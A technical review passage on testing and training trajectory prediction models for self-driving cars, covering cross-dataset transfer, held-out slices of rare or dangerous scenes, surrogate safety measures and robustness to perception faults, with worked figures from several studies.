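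These figures can be used to estimate how much of MTR's loss of accuracy came from the format. In the study by Li and colleagues, its minFDE rose from 0.84 m on the dataset it was trained on to 12.88 m on the other, an increase of 12.0 m. If a properly aligned test had given 3.14 m, the format would account for 9.7 m of that increase, or about 80%. The estimate is only rough, because it compares two versions of Argoverse and two prediction horizons. Li and colleagues say that the input format was the same for both datasets, but data converted to the same format can still differ. For example, Argoverse 1 has no vehicle sizes.

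Very large errors at short horizons are another reason to check the format. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) reports a final error of 7.08 m after one second for a network trained on US motorway recordings and tested where two Chinese expressways merge. Even a car making an emergency stop at 8 m/s² ends up only 4 m short of its constant-velocity position after one second (½ · 8 · 1²), so unfamiliar driving alone can hardly explain an average error of 7 m. The paper attributes the error to the road layout and patterns of interaction, but a tester who sees such a number should first check the units, time steps and coordinate axes.

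### More data or better chosen data

Feng and colleagues trained networks on all the UniTraj datasets combined, more than two million samples from 15 cities. They took first place on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time without changing the network design. Because the combined data included nuScenes' own training set, the result shows that data from elsewhere can improve predictions in a familiar place, but it provides little evidence of how well the networks would predict in a place missing from the training data.

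A smaller dataset can prepare a network better for new places than a larger one. Demmler and colleagues' Bosch dataset has 90,000 scenarios from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California, while Argoverse 2 has 250,000. On the Bosch test data, QCNet had a minADE of 2.15 m for its most probable path when trained on Argoverse 2, compared with 0.99 m when trained on the Bosch data. The gap was smaller on the Argoverse 2 test data, at 1.49 m when trained on the Bosch data and 0.83 m when trained on Argoverse 2. The Bosch dataset transferred better, probably because it covers more kinds of driving. It includes country roads and motorways, with speeds up to 150 km/h, while Argoverse 2 concentrates on city centres and reaches about 70 km/h.

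Demmler and colleagues also compared the two locations within their own dataset, where the data format is the same. The table shows minADE over six modes.

| Trained on | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.50 m | 0.39 m |
| Sunnyvale | 0.93 m | 0.43 m |
| Both | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |

The network trained only on Stuttgart data did better in Sunnyvale than the one trained on Sunnyvale data. The change of country thus hurt it less than having too little data hurt the local network. The Stuttgart set is both larger and more varied, with an even balance of urban and rural driving, so the experiment does not show how much each advantage contributed. A fair comparison would cut the Stuttgart set to the size of the Sunnyvale one.

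Adding detail to each scenario did not make up for a lack of varied scenarios. Demmler and colleagues added speed limits, stop lines, vehicle dimensions and other information missing from Argoverse 2 to QCNet's inputs, separately and together. QCNet's minADE over six modes stayed at 0.47 m in every case.

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, looked for a way to choose training data before training a prediction model. They trained one network on 24 datasets to convert each scene into a short vector, so that scenes with similar movement and layout lie close together. They then summarised each dataset by the mean and spread of its vectors, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, for each pair. Across 552 pairs of training and test datasets,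 a smaller divergence went with better transfer. The divergence can change when the training and test datasets are swapped, which suits the problem because transfer can change too. A network trained on motorways and city streets may be prepared for city streets, while one trained only on city streets is less likely to be prepared for both.

The method needs recordings from the target area, so it cannot help with a place where nobody has driven yet. It is most useful for deciding which existing datasets to add. Westny and colleagues warn against pooling all available datasets, because earlier work found that irrelevant or poor data can make predictions worse.

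*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) makes a stronger claim for variety. It tests on Argoverse 2 and includes training on about 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan, which was recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas. It measures how unexpected a scene is to a model, not the error of a predicted path in metres, which limits what it shows about trajectory prediction. Argoverse 2 also includes Pittsburgh, so the test data are not entirely from new cities.

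### Telling overfitting from a harder test set

When a network's error is higher on a second dataset, the network may have overfitted, or the second dataset may be harder for any predictor. If there is enough data to train on both, a comparison on the same test set separates the two causes. Write E(A→B) for the error of a network trained on dataset A and tested on B. The excess error from training elsewhere is

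E(A→B) / E(B→B) − 1

Both errors come from the same test scenarios, so the difficulty of those scenarios affects both. Taking this into account considerably changes the interpretation of the results in Yao's thesis.

| Network and direction | Increase from home to away | Excess over the same design trained there |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet, Argoverse 2 to Waymo | 46% | 60% |
| QCNet, Waymo to Argoverse 2 | 102% | 84% |
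| FMAE, Argoverse 2 to Waymo | 76% | 96% |
| FMAE, Waymo to Argoverse 2 | 82% | 63% |

FMAE now transfers better to the other dataset when trained on Waymo than when trained on Argoverse 2. QCNet still transfers worse when trained on Waymo, but by a smaller margin. The surprising result after the swap was therefore partly due to Argoverse 2 being the harder test. The comparison is still imperfect because the networks trained on Waymo had more than twice as much data.

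An easier test set can hide overfitting in the same way. In Yao's thesis, a polynomial-based model trained on Argoverse 2 had a 39% higher error on Waymo than the same model trained on Waymo (1.139 m versus 0.821 m). Comparing only the first model's errors on the two datasets would miss this, because its error was 2% lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2 (1.161 m).

There is often too little data from a new city to train a second network. A tester can instead measure the difficulty of each scenario with a predictor that needs no training. Feng and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method that smooths the recorded positions and extends the movement. They call its error at the final predicted position the Kalman difficulty. A tester can group the scenarios of both datasets by this score and compare the network's errors within each group. If the network does worse in the new city even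 on scenarios of equal difficulty, harder movement does not explain the gap. However, the score does not account for the map or other agents, so two scenarios with the same score may still differ in how crowded or complicated they are.

A change in how networks rank is another sign of overfitting, because a harder test set tends to raise all errors together. *STEP* (2025) found that a network called FJMP matched Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but did much worse on the rounD roundabouts, which neither had trained on. If a network loses to a simple rule, that is stronger evidence, once format errors have been ruled out. In *TRAJEVO*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and refine short prediction rules for pedestrians. On a dataset not used in training, the rules beat the neural networks they tested by more than 20%, although the networks had far more capacity to learn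 how people walk.

A tester can also check for a suspected pattern directly. For example, to find out whether a network has memorised a map format, the tester can add points along the straight lanes without changing their shape. The road is the same, so any substantial change in the prediction comes from how the map is drawn.

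## Slicing the data to test and retrain on rare situations

A slice is a subset of a dataset chosen by a stated property, such as sharp turns or near-collisions. A tester can score a predictor on the slice separately, or leave the slice out of training to test how the predictor performs in situations that were rare in its training data. Unlike testing on another dataset, slicing doesn't require recordings from elsewhere in a matching format.

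### How to hold out a slice

1. Choose a property that might matter, such as the number of agents, the risk of a collision or the city.
2. Write a program that computes the property for every scene.
3. Set a cut-off, such as the highest 15% of values.
4. Hold out the scenes beyond the cut-off, known as the tail, as the test set.
5. Split the remaining scenes at random into a training set and a validation set, and train the predictor on the training set.
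6. Compare the predictor's error on the held-out scenes with its error on the validation set.

As with a second dataset, a higher error in the last step may only mean that the held-out scenes are harder for any predictor. To check this, the tester can train a second copy of the model on an equally large set that includes other scenes from the tail, then test both copies on the held-out scenes. Any extra error in the first copy comes from the lack of such scenes in its training data.

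Small slices give uncertain results. A slice containing 1% of the Argoverse 2 test set has about 250 scenarios. If a predictor misses in 20% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 25%, so another predictor with a miss rate of 24% may be no worse. Checking many slices also produces false alarms. If a tester compares two equally good predictors on 20 independent slices at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It is safer to choose the slices in advance, or to confirm a surprising result on fresh data.

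### Slices by manoeuvre, road and place

The simplest slices use tags that describe what an agent does. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to give each track in Waymo's dataset one or more of eleven tags. Some describe the path (straight or not) or the behaviour (starting, stopping, standing still). Others record how long the agent had been visible before the prediction, and whether Waymo's prediction contest scored the track.

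Waymo tagged about 7% of all tracks for the contest because they showed interesting behaviour. The table gives the minADE for vehicles.

| Model | Contest tracks | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 m | 0.64 m |
| LSTM | 2.03 m | 0.39 m |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 m | 0.81 m |

MotionCNN, which came third in the contest, was the best of the three models on contest tracks but the worst on all the others, even though it could make six predictions and constant velocity only one. It had trained only on contest tracks, while the LSTM, a simple recurrent network that uses neither the map nor other agents, had trained on all tracks. The two networks also differ in design, but the result is a reason to avoid training only on the interesting part of a dataset.

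A tester can combine tags to find more specific situations, such as a cyclist who starts moving in front of the ego vehicle. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues recommend considering the ego vehicle's position, because an error in predicting the path of a pedestrian ahead of the vehicle matters more than the same error for one behind it.

Automatic tags can be wrong. Programs calculate acceleration from differences between positions, which magnifies tracking errors. At ten samples a second, a 5 cm error in one position changes the calculated acceleration at that moment by 2 · 0.05/0.1² = 10 m/s², more than the deceleration in an emergency stop. Unless the tester smooths the tracks first, a "hard braking" slice may consist largely of tracking errors.

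Slicing by road layout requires a way to measure how similar two maps are. Slicing by place is easier because the tester only has to hold out one city. Within a single dataset, the sensors and map format usually stay the same, which avoids the conversion problems of testing on a different dataset. But cities differ in many ways at once, including their roads, traffic density and driving habits, so a poor result in the held-out city does not show which difference caused it. Most driving data come from the United States, Western Europe and East Asia, as Hagenus and colleagues point out, so slicing these data cannot test a predictor for regions where no data have been recorded.

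### Measuring danger without crashes

Public datasets contain almost no crashes. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which estimate from ordinary driving how close it came to a crash. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two agents would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching another from behind,

TTC = gap / closing speed

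If the gap is 20 m and the rear car is 5 m/s faster, the TTC is 20/5 = 4 seconds.

Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the rear car alone. If that car is travelling at 15 m/s, its headway is 20/15 ≈ 1.3 seconds. Headway reveals a danger that TTC misses. If a car follows 10 m behind another and both travel at 25 m/s, the TTC is infinite because the gap is not closing. The headway is only 0.4 seconds, which leaves the driver almost no time to react if the car in front brakes.

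A third measure is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. In the first example, the rear car can match the front car's speed within the gap by braking very gently, at 5²/(2 · 20) ≈ 0.6 m/s². For paths that cross, researchers compare when each agent would reach the crossing point, so agents that would arrive in 3 and 3.5 seconds are half a second apart.

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, use the inverse of TTC, so that a higher value means more danger. Write Δc for the position of another agent relative to the target agent, and Δv for its relative velocity. The risk is the highest value, over all times and all other agents, of

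max(0, −Δc · Δv) / ‖Δc‖²

For the 20 m gap, this gives 20 · 5/20² = 0.25 per second, the inverse of 4 seconds. However, the formula can give a high score to two agents that are not on course to collide. If two cars pass in opposite lanes with 3.5 m between their centres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, their score peaks at 20/(2 · 3.5) ≈ 2.9 per second. This corresponds to a TTC of 0.35 seconds, although neither car is in danger.

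This flaw may explain why, in the same paper, Rao and colleagues' predictor, SAIL, had a lower minFDE on the riskiest 1% of nuScenes cases (1.50 m) than on the riskiest 2% (1.70 m). They suggest that the top 1% includes predictable dangers such as steady close following. But steady following has a closing speed near zero, so the formula should give it a low risk score. Ordinary oncoming traffic is more likely to score high.

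### Finding the danger that drivers avoided

A recording can look safe because somebody reacted in time. If a driver notices a pedestrian about to cross and brakes early, the time to collision (TTC) never becomes short. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) finds such scenes by calculating what would have happened without the reaction.

Their program first scores each agent's recorded behaviour. It combines features of the agent's own movement, such as speed, acceleration and unusual paths, with surrogate safety measures for each pair of agents. It takes the most dangerous value each feature reaches during the scene and adds these values up with fixed weights. The program then scores the agent again, replacing its recorded future with one in which it continues along its lane at constant speed, like a distracted driver, while the other agents behave as recorded. The agent's final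 score is the higher of the two. The scene's score is a weighted sum of its agents' scores, adjusted for the number of agents, with more weight on agents near those to be predicted.

Stoler and colleagues applied this to about 170,000 Waymo scenes and held out the 20% with the highest scores. They measured the collision rate as the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the recorded paths of other agents. The rate rose from 0.044 on the validation set to 0.100 on the held-out scenes for the transformer MTR, and from 0.042 to 0.099 for A-VRNN, a recurrent network. Under a random split, MTR's rate hardly changed (0.062 and 0.061).

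Part of the increase comes from the scenes themselves. Even the recorded paths overlapped more often in the held-out scenes (a rate of 0.017, compared with 0.005), although hardly any of these overlaps can be real crashes. After subtracting these rates, MTR's collision rate is still more than double what it was before, at 0.083 compared with 0.039.

MTR's minFDE was 1.59 m on both sets, so a tester who looked only at displacement error would have found nothing wrong. Scoring scenes on what might have happened, as well as on recorded behaviour, made the test somewhat harder. MTR's held-out collision rate was 0.100, compared with 0.088 when Stoler and colleagues scored scenes on recorded behaviour alone.

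### Three held-out tails from the same scenes

Different studies hold out scenes based on different properties, which makes their results hard to compare. *ControlledShifts*, the August 2026 benchmark by Navarro and colleagues, puts several slices into one framework. A characterisation function c turns each scene s into a number or vector, c(s). A splitting function f then assigns the scene to the seen part, for training and validation, or to the unseen part, for testing. To add a slice, a tester only has to supply a new c and f.

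Navarro and colleagues used about 45,000 Waymo scenes and made a new split for each slice, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

| Slice | What c computes | What f holds out |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | number of agents that human reviewers judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle | the scenes with the most such agents |
| EgoSafeShift | a SafeShift score from the ego vehicle's point of view | the scenes with the highest scores |
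| Environments | a vector that describes the road network as a graph | the groups of maps that differ most clearly from the rest |

The BackgroundAgents test also deletes the irrelevant agents from the held-out scenes, so it combines a slice with a perturbation. The Environments test holds out mostly long, straight roads with few crossings. These are unusual in the dataset but not complicated.

The comparison includes four transformers (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR) with 1.5 to 27 million parameters. The fifth model is a small naive network that receives only the ego vehicle's past, without a map or other agents. The table shows the percentage change in each model's error between the validation set and the test set, averaged over the five models.

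| Held-out slice | minFDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21% | −22% |
| EgoSafeShift | +11% | +26% |
| Environments | +13% | −5% |

The safety slice changed minFDE the least and increased collisions the most, much as in *SafeShift*. The deletions probably explain part of the fall in collisions on BackgroundAgents, because a predicted path cannot hit a deleted agent.

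On the held-out roads in Environments, minFDE fell by 4.6% for the naive network, which extends the ego vehicle's past movement, but rose by an average of 17% for the four transformers, which use the map. This suggests that the transformers had overfitted to the road layouts in their training data.

### Working out quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues summarise each model's results in two scores. Both use the ratio of a reference model's error m to the predictor's error:

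ρ = m(reference) / m(predictor)

A ratio above 1 means that the predictor does better than the reference. For each measure, they calculate the ratio on the seen and unseen parts and take the geometric mean:

√(ρ_seen · ρ_unseen)

They then average the results over five measures: Brier-minFDE, minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate. The reference for the quality score is the naive network on the same slice, and the reference for the stability score is the same predictor trained and tested with a random split.

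On EgoSafeShift, the naive network had a minFDE of 10.961 m on the seen part and 11.294 m on the unseen part. Wayformer had 2.113 m and 2.356 m. Its quality for this measure is

√(10.961/2.113 · 11.294/2.356) = √(5.19 · 4.79) ≈ 4.99

Wayformer's error is thus about a fifth of the naive network's. The same calculation for collision rate gives a different picture:

√(0.049/0.052 · 0.053/0.066) = √(0.94 · 0.80) ≈ 0.87

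Wayformer is five times as accurate by minFDE as a network that cannot detect other agents, but its predicted paths hit other agents more often. Its overall quality on this slice, averaged over the five measures, is 3.26. An engineer who read only that average would miss the collisions, so a test report should list each measure separately.

Stability is harder to interpret. With a random split, Wayformer had a minFDE of 2.306 m on the seen part and 2.327 m on the unseen part. Its stability on EgoSafeShift is therefore

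√(2.306/2.113 · 2.327/2.356) = √(1.09 · 0.99) ≈ 1.04

The score is above 1, which seems to suggest that holding out the dangerous scenes helped Wayformer, even though its error was 11% higher on the unseen part than on the seen part. This happened because removing the dangerous scenes left an easier validation set, on which the error dropped from 2.306 to 2.113 m. On the dangerous scenes, Wayformer's error was only 1% higher than on a random test set, so most of the 11% gap comes from the easier validation set. Measuring how much not training on dangerous scenes hurt Wayformer would require training it on a random split and testing it on unseen scenes from the same dangerous tail.

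The naive network is an even clearer example of the problem, with the highest stability of all the models on Environments (1.19) and by far the largest minFDE.

Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per slice, so small differences may be due to chance. Under the random split, where no real difference should exist, the collision rates of individual models changed by up to 7% between validation and test. The 5% fall in collisions on Environments is within that range, but the 26% rise on the safety slice is well outside it. The researchers also cut MTR from 60 million to 27 million parameters to save computing power, so its results do not represent the full model.

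AutoBot's figures should also be read with caution. Its minADE under the random split was 2.48 m, almost the same as its minFDE of 2.52 m, whereas the other models' minADE was less than 40% of their minFDE. Its collision rate, by far the lowest, should be checked before anyone relies on it.

### New combinations of familiar situations

Some rare situations are combinations of common ones. A predictor may have trained on many cars that slow down for a crossing and many cyclists who overtake on the right, but never on both at once. To test such cases, *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) describes each agent's situation in two parts. The ego context covers the agent's own movement, its lane, and nearby signs and lights. "Ego" here means the agent whose path the model predicts, not the self-driving car. The social context covers the positions and movements of the surrounding agents.

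They computed both descriptions for about 500,000 Waymo tracks, using only the history. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it, reduced each description to 16 numbers. A clustering program sorted the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts for each type of agent, or 121 possible combinations.

In the closed-world test, the predictor has trained on each context but not on the held-out combinations. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts did not appear in training. For both tests, Stoler and colleagues held out contexts in which a Kalman filter makes large errors. They averaged the scores over levels of difficulty so that the many easy cases would not dominate.

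A small version of MTR had errors 5.0% higher on new combinations and 14.7% higher on new contexts. These figures average the changes in minADE, minFDE and Brier-minFDE. For minFDE alone, the increases were 7.8% and 19.0%. Both test sets were about 20% harder than their validation sets, as measured by the Kalman filter's error, so the difference between the tests is probably due to the new contexts and not to harder movement.

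### Giving rare cases more weight

When a model does poorly on a slice of rare cases, one remedy is to make those cases count for more in training. Oversampling repeats them, undersampling discards some of the common cases, and reweighting multiplies the error on each case by a chosen weight. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* why each can fail. Oversampling can lead the network to memorise the few cases it repeats, and undersampling and reweighting reduce the amount of data that effectively shapes the network.

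The standard formula for effective sample size shows how large this loss can be:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 99 common cases each have a weight of 1, and one rare case has a weight of 99 so that it counts as much as all the others together. The effective sample size is then n_eff = 198²/9,900 ≈ 4, so the average over these 100 cases is about as unreliable as an average over four equally weighted ones.

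Rao and colleagues compare several remedies on pedestrian data with a 4.8-second horizon. The first four rows of the table use the same network, Trajectron++. Resampling here means the hard cases appear more often in training.

| Training method | minFDE, hardest 1% | minFDE, all but the hardest 5% | minFDE, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.54 m | 0.26 m | 0.32 m |
| Resampling | 2.17 m | 0.41 m | 0.47 m |
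| Reweighting | 2.47 m | 0.26 m | 0.32 m |
| Contrastive learning | 2.33 m | 0.27 m | 0.32 m |
| SAIL | 1.69 m | 0.25 m | 0.27 m |

Resampling reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by 15% but raised it on common cases by 58%. Across the hardest 5%, the error rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.52 m. Reweighting had little effect either way.

Resampling can do much less damage to overall accuracy when there is more data. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) tried resampling with QCNet on Waymo's data. The minADE on the hardest 1% of cases fell from 4.81 to 4.30 m, while the minFDE on all cases rose by 2%, from 0.654 to 0.668 m. On Argoverse 2, the minFDE on all cases rose by 5%.

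Weighting by danger instead of difficulty has not worked well by itself either. *SafeShift* weights each agent's training error by its risk score, gives the network a risk score calculated from the history alone, and adds a training signal that favours the predicted path with the fewest collisions. Together, these changes cut the collision rate on the held-out scenes by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN. MTR's collision rate rose by 3% with only the weights and the score as an input, and fell by 7% with only the collision signal.

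The full remedy also raised MTR's minFDE on the held-out scenes from 1.59 to 1.91 m, or 20%. Stoler and colleagues call the loss slight and attribute it to a conflict between two training signals, one favouring the path closest to the recording and the other the path with the fewest collisions. A-VRNN, which did not have the first signal, improved its minFDE by 11%. The remedy reduced MTR's collisions on the validation set by about as much as on the held-out scenes, so it made predictions more cautious in general without closing the gap between the two. MTR's collision rate on the dangerous scenes was still 0.086, about twice its original rate on the others.

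### Helping the network tell hard cases apart

Makansi and colleagues traced the problem to the network's internal vectors. The vectors for hard cases were close to those for easy ones, so whatever made the hard cases different had little influence on the prediction. To fix this, they added contrastive learning, a training signal that moves the vectors of equally difficult cases closer together and those of easy and hard cases further apart. They measured each case's difficulty by the error of a Kalman filter.

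More recent methods refine this idea. Because a rare scene can be easy to predict and a common one can be dangerous, SAIL scores each case on an existing predictor's error, the collision risk, and how irregularly the agent moves, measured from its jerk and how fast it turns. During training, the network also processes altered copies of each track, for example with some points missing, and learns to represent each copy like the original. Every five passes through the data, SAIL sorts the network's vectors into five groups. Training then pulls vectors in the same group together, most strongly those that are still far apart. *AMD* (2025) likewise combines contrastive learning with several definitions of a rare case.

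On nuScenes, over a horizon of only 2 seconds, SAIL had a minFDE of 1.58 m on the hardest 1% of cases, compared with 2.22 m for the next best method. But its minADE on common cases was 0.16 m, slightly worse than the 0.14 m of the best other method. SAIL makes 25 predictions for each agent, so its best-of-K errors cannot be compared with those of models that make six.

*LongComp* changes how the network processes unfamiliar situations by adding three layers of twelve small networks, called modules, between MTR's encoder and decoder. A gating network uses the 16 numbers that describe the ego context and the 16 that describe the social context to calculate how strongly each module's output should influence the next layer. This is meant to let a new combination of contexts activate a new mixture of modules, each of which has learned something useful from familiar combinations.

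They also added a difficulty head, a single layer that uses the resulting vector to estimate how far off a Kalman filter would be after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. The true errors can be computed during training because the recordings include what each agent did next. To estimate these errors well, the network has to represent signs that an agent is about to change how it is moving, and the decoder can use these signs too. The two additions together have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

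Stoler and colleagues report that these changes reduced the gaps from 5.0% to 2.8% on new combinations and from 14.7% to 11.5% on new contexts. However, they compared the improved model's errors on unseen cases with the original MTR's errors on seen cases, and the improved model was also better on seen cases. Compared with its own errors on seen cases, its gap is 7.2% on new combinations, larger than the original 5.0%, and 12.8% on new contexts. The changes still reduced minFDE on unseen cases, but only by about 3% in both tests, from 4.99 to 4.84 m and from 5.15 to 5.01 m.

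### Generating more of the rare cases

Another way to avoid repeating the same few scenes is to create variations of them. GALTraj, a method by Park and colleagues, trains the predictor normally for two thirds of the planned time, then marks every scene in which the prediction error for at least one agent exceeds a set limit. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces new futures for these scenes.

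GALTraj varies some agents' futures more than others. For an agent whose future the predictor got wrong, the diffusion model starts from the recorded future with a little noise added, which preserves the rare manoeuvre. Agents that interact with it may vary more, and the rest can take entirely new paths. Rules discourage these new paths from leaving the road or causing collisions. GALTraj then moves the boundary between history and future a little later, which gives the predictor new inputs as well as new futures to predict.

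GALTraj reduced QCNet's minADE on the hardest 1% of cases in Waymo's data from 4.81 to 3.43 m and its minFDE on all cases from 0.654 to 0.558 m, so it helped with common cases too. Generating scenes without these controls lowered the minADE on the hardest 1% only to 4.56 m. The marked scenes made up less than 5% of the training data. GALTraj lengthened each pass through the training data by at most 36%, but it does not slow the predictor down in the car.

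Researchers usually choose the "hardest 1%" of cases by the errors of one existing model. Some of those errors are bad luck, so another model will tend to do better on the same cases even if it is no better overall. Park and colleagues therefore also report the error that each model exceeds for only one agent in a thousand, and these agents can differ between models. Resampling reduced this error by 5%, about half its gain on the preselected cases. GALTraj reduced it by 28%, compared with 29% on the preselected cases, so luck in choosing the cases does not explain its advantage.

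GALTraj can vary a U-turn that is in the recordings, but it has no examples of a manoeuvre that nobody recorded. A large error can also come from a faulty track, in which case the method would add variations of the fault to the training data. An engineer who uses it should check a sample of the marked scenes first.

### Separate models for separate regions

Hagenus and colleagues propose region-specific models for places that differ from the rest of the data. Each model is trained only on recordings from the area where it will be used, so it does not have to fit road layouts and habits found only elsewhere. The survey gives no measurements of how well this works, and splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples of rare events.

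In the Bosch experiment by Demmler and colleagues, the network trained only in Sunnyvale did worse there than the networks trained on both locations or on Stuttgart alone. A region-specific model therefore has to be compared with one trained on all the data, using the same local test scenes. If there are few local recordings, the model trained on all the data is likely to do better.

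## Testing and training with ordinary input faults

Slices contain only recorded situations, and their tracks are cleaner than those a car produces as it drives. Testers can measure the effect of this difference by adding typical perception faults to the clean recordings.

### Simulating each fault at a realistic size

| Fault | How to simulate it | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | Add an error that drifts from step to step | Error in metres at several noise levels |
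| Wrong heading | Turn the last observed heading by 5°, 10° and 20° | Predicted paths that leave the road |
| Late detection | Keep only the last one, two or five positions | Whether constant velocity now does better |
| Tracking gap | Delete a run of consecutive positions | Error by length of the gap |
| Identity switch | Join one agent's early history to a neighbour's recent one | Sudden turns or changes of speed |
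| Missing agent | Delete the agent from the input only | Predicted paths that hit the deleted agent |
| Missing or wrong map | Remove the map, shift it, or use one built from camera images | Off-road rate on the true map |

All of these are measurement errors, so the recorded future is still the correct reference. This is true even when an agent is missing from the input, because other drivers still react to a cyclist that the perception system fails to detect.

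The size of each fault should be based on the errors of the car's own perception system, which may be larger than expected. Xu, Chambon and colleagues ran several camera-based trackers on nuScenes in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (2023). Three of the trackers had average position errors of 0.55 to 0.64 m for the vehicles they found, and the published counts imply that these three missed about two thirds of the vehicle positions.

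Position errors also tend to persist. If a tracker places a car 10 cm too far left, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, simulate this with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random drift that keeps returning towards zero:

e(t+1) = (1 − θΔt) · e(t) + σ√Δt · ξ(t)

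Here e is the position error, Δt is the time step, θ sets how quickly old errors fade, σ sets the size of new ones, and ξ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. Each pedestrian's σ is drawn from the measured errors of a real tracker.

Independent noise distorts speed estimates more than drifting noise does, but averaging removes more of it. At ten samples a second, independent position errors of 10 cm cause an error of about 1.4 m/s (√2 · 0.1/0.1) in a speed calculated from two successive positions. If errors of the same size drift, with each keeping 95% of the previous one, the speed error is only about 0.3 m/s. Averaging ten positions reduces the independent errors to about 3 cm but the drifting ones only to about 9 cm. A network trained on independent noise may therefore learn to smooth out jitter without learning to allow for a lasting offset.

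Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested how adding noise in training affected three predictors on real tracker output for pedestrians filmed by a street camera in Oxford. VISTA had a minADE of 1.56 m when trained without noise, 0.92 m with independent noise and 0.64 m with drifting noise. Switching from independent to drifting noise made less difference for the other two predictors, whose errors fell from 0.60 to 0.58 m and from 0.70 to 0.60 m.

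Heading errors matter because many predictors first rotate the scene so that the agent faces a fixed direction. If the heading is wrong by an angle φ, a point at distance r is displaced by 2r · sin(φ/2). A 5° error shifts a junction 50 m ahead by 4.4 m, more than the width of a lane.

A fault can increase the error by removing information the predictor needs or by producing an input unlike anything in its training data. Retraining on faulty data helps to separate these causes. If the original model's error is E₀ on clean data and E₁ with the fault, and the error with the fault is E₂ after retraining, then E₁ − E₂ estimates how much of the increase came from the unfamiliar input. The remaining increase, E₂ − E₀, is an upper limit on the effect of lost information, because better training might reduce E₂ further.

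A small increase in error can also mean that the model does not use the input. When Xu and colleagues removed the map from ViP3D, a network that predicts paths directly from camera images, its minFDE stayed at 5.94 m. LaPred, a conventional predictor that does use the map, had a minFDE of 3.90 m with the same detections and tracks.

### Three faults from a test vehicle

Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, tested models on deliberately extreme versions of faults they had encountered when running predictors in a vehicle. They removed the whole map, kept only the last observation, or turned the last observed heading by 90°.

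They tested four models on 63,645 Waymo tracks, with the dataset's standard history length and prediction horizon. Two of the models, a constant-velocity model and an LSTM, use neither the map nor other agents. MotionCNN receives the scene as a stack of images, and MultiPath++ receives it as lists of numbers that include speeds. For each fault, they then trained a new copy of each affected network on the original data plus a copy of that data with the fault added. The table shows minADE in metres, with the increase over the same network's error on clean input in brackets.

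| Fault | Model | Clean | With fault | Clean, retrained | With fault, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 (+111%) | 1.35 | 1.59 (+18%) |
| No map | MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 (+72%) | 1.56 | 1.81 (+16%) |
| One observation | LSTM | 5.16 | 9.44 (+83%) | 5.17 | 9.37 (+81%) |
| One observation | MotionCNN | 1.39 | 3.96 (+185%) | 1.34 | 1.75 (+31%) |
| One observation | MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.49 (+86%) | 1.28 | 2.40 (+87.5%) |
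| Heading off by 90° | LSTM | 5.16 | 23.45 (+354%) | 5.39 | 6.30 (+17%) |
| Heading off by 90° | MotionCNN | 1.39 | 18.74 (+1,248%) | 1.45 | 1.46 (+1%) |
| Heading off by 90° | MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 20.70 (+1,445%) | 1.33 | 1.31 (−1.5%) |

The constant velocity model had an error of 8.83 m throughout, because it uses only the last position and velocity. It beat all three networks when the heading was wrong, and it beat the LSTM when there was only a single observation, even after the LSTM had trained for that fault.

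Without a map, MotionCNN's error rose by 1.54 m, mostly because the input was unfamiliar. Retraining removed 1.34 m of that increase, so lost information accounts for at most 0.20 m. Retraining also improved MultiPath++ without a map, but raised its error on clean input from 1.34 to 1.56 m. An engineer would have to decide whether maps are missing often enough to justify that higher error.

After retraining, the largest increase in error from a fault was 87.5%, for MultiPath++, compared with 86% for the same fault before retraining. Retraining still slightly reduced the model's error in metres, both with and without the fault. Lost information can't explain most of the remaining error, because MotionCNN reached an error of 1.75 m from a single observation. It did so even though its images don't show the agent's speed, which MultiPath++ receives directly.

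The near-perfect recovery from heading errors also calls for caution. Every faulty example had the same 90° error, so a network only had to learn to recognise and undo one rotation. This is little evidence of how it would handle an error of 30°. Training with a new random angle for each example would prepare it better.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that retraining does not guarantee robustness to unforeseen faults, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong on the road. This argument is untested in the published tables, which give results for each retrained copy only on the fault it was trained for. Testing the copy trained without maps on wrong headings, for example, would show whether its robustness extends to another fault.

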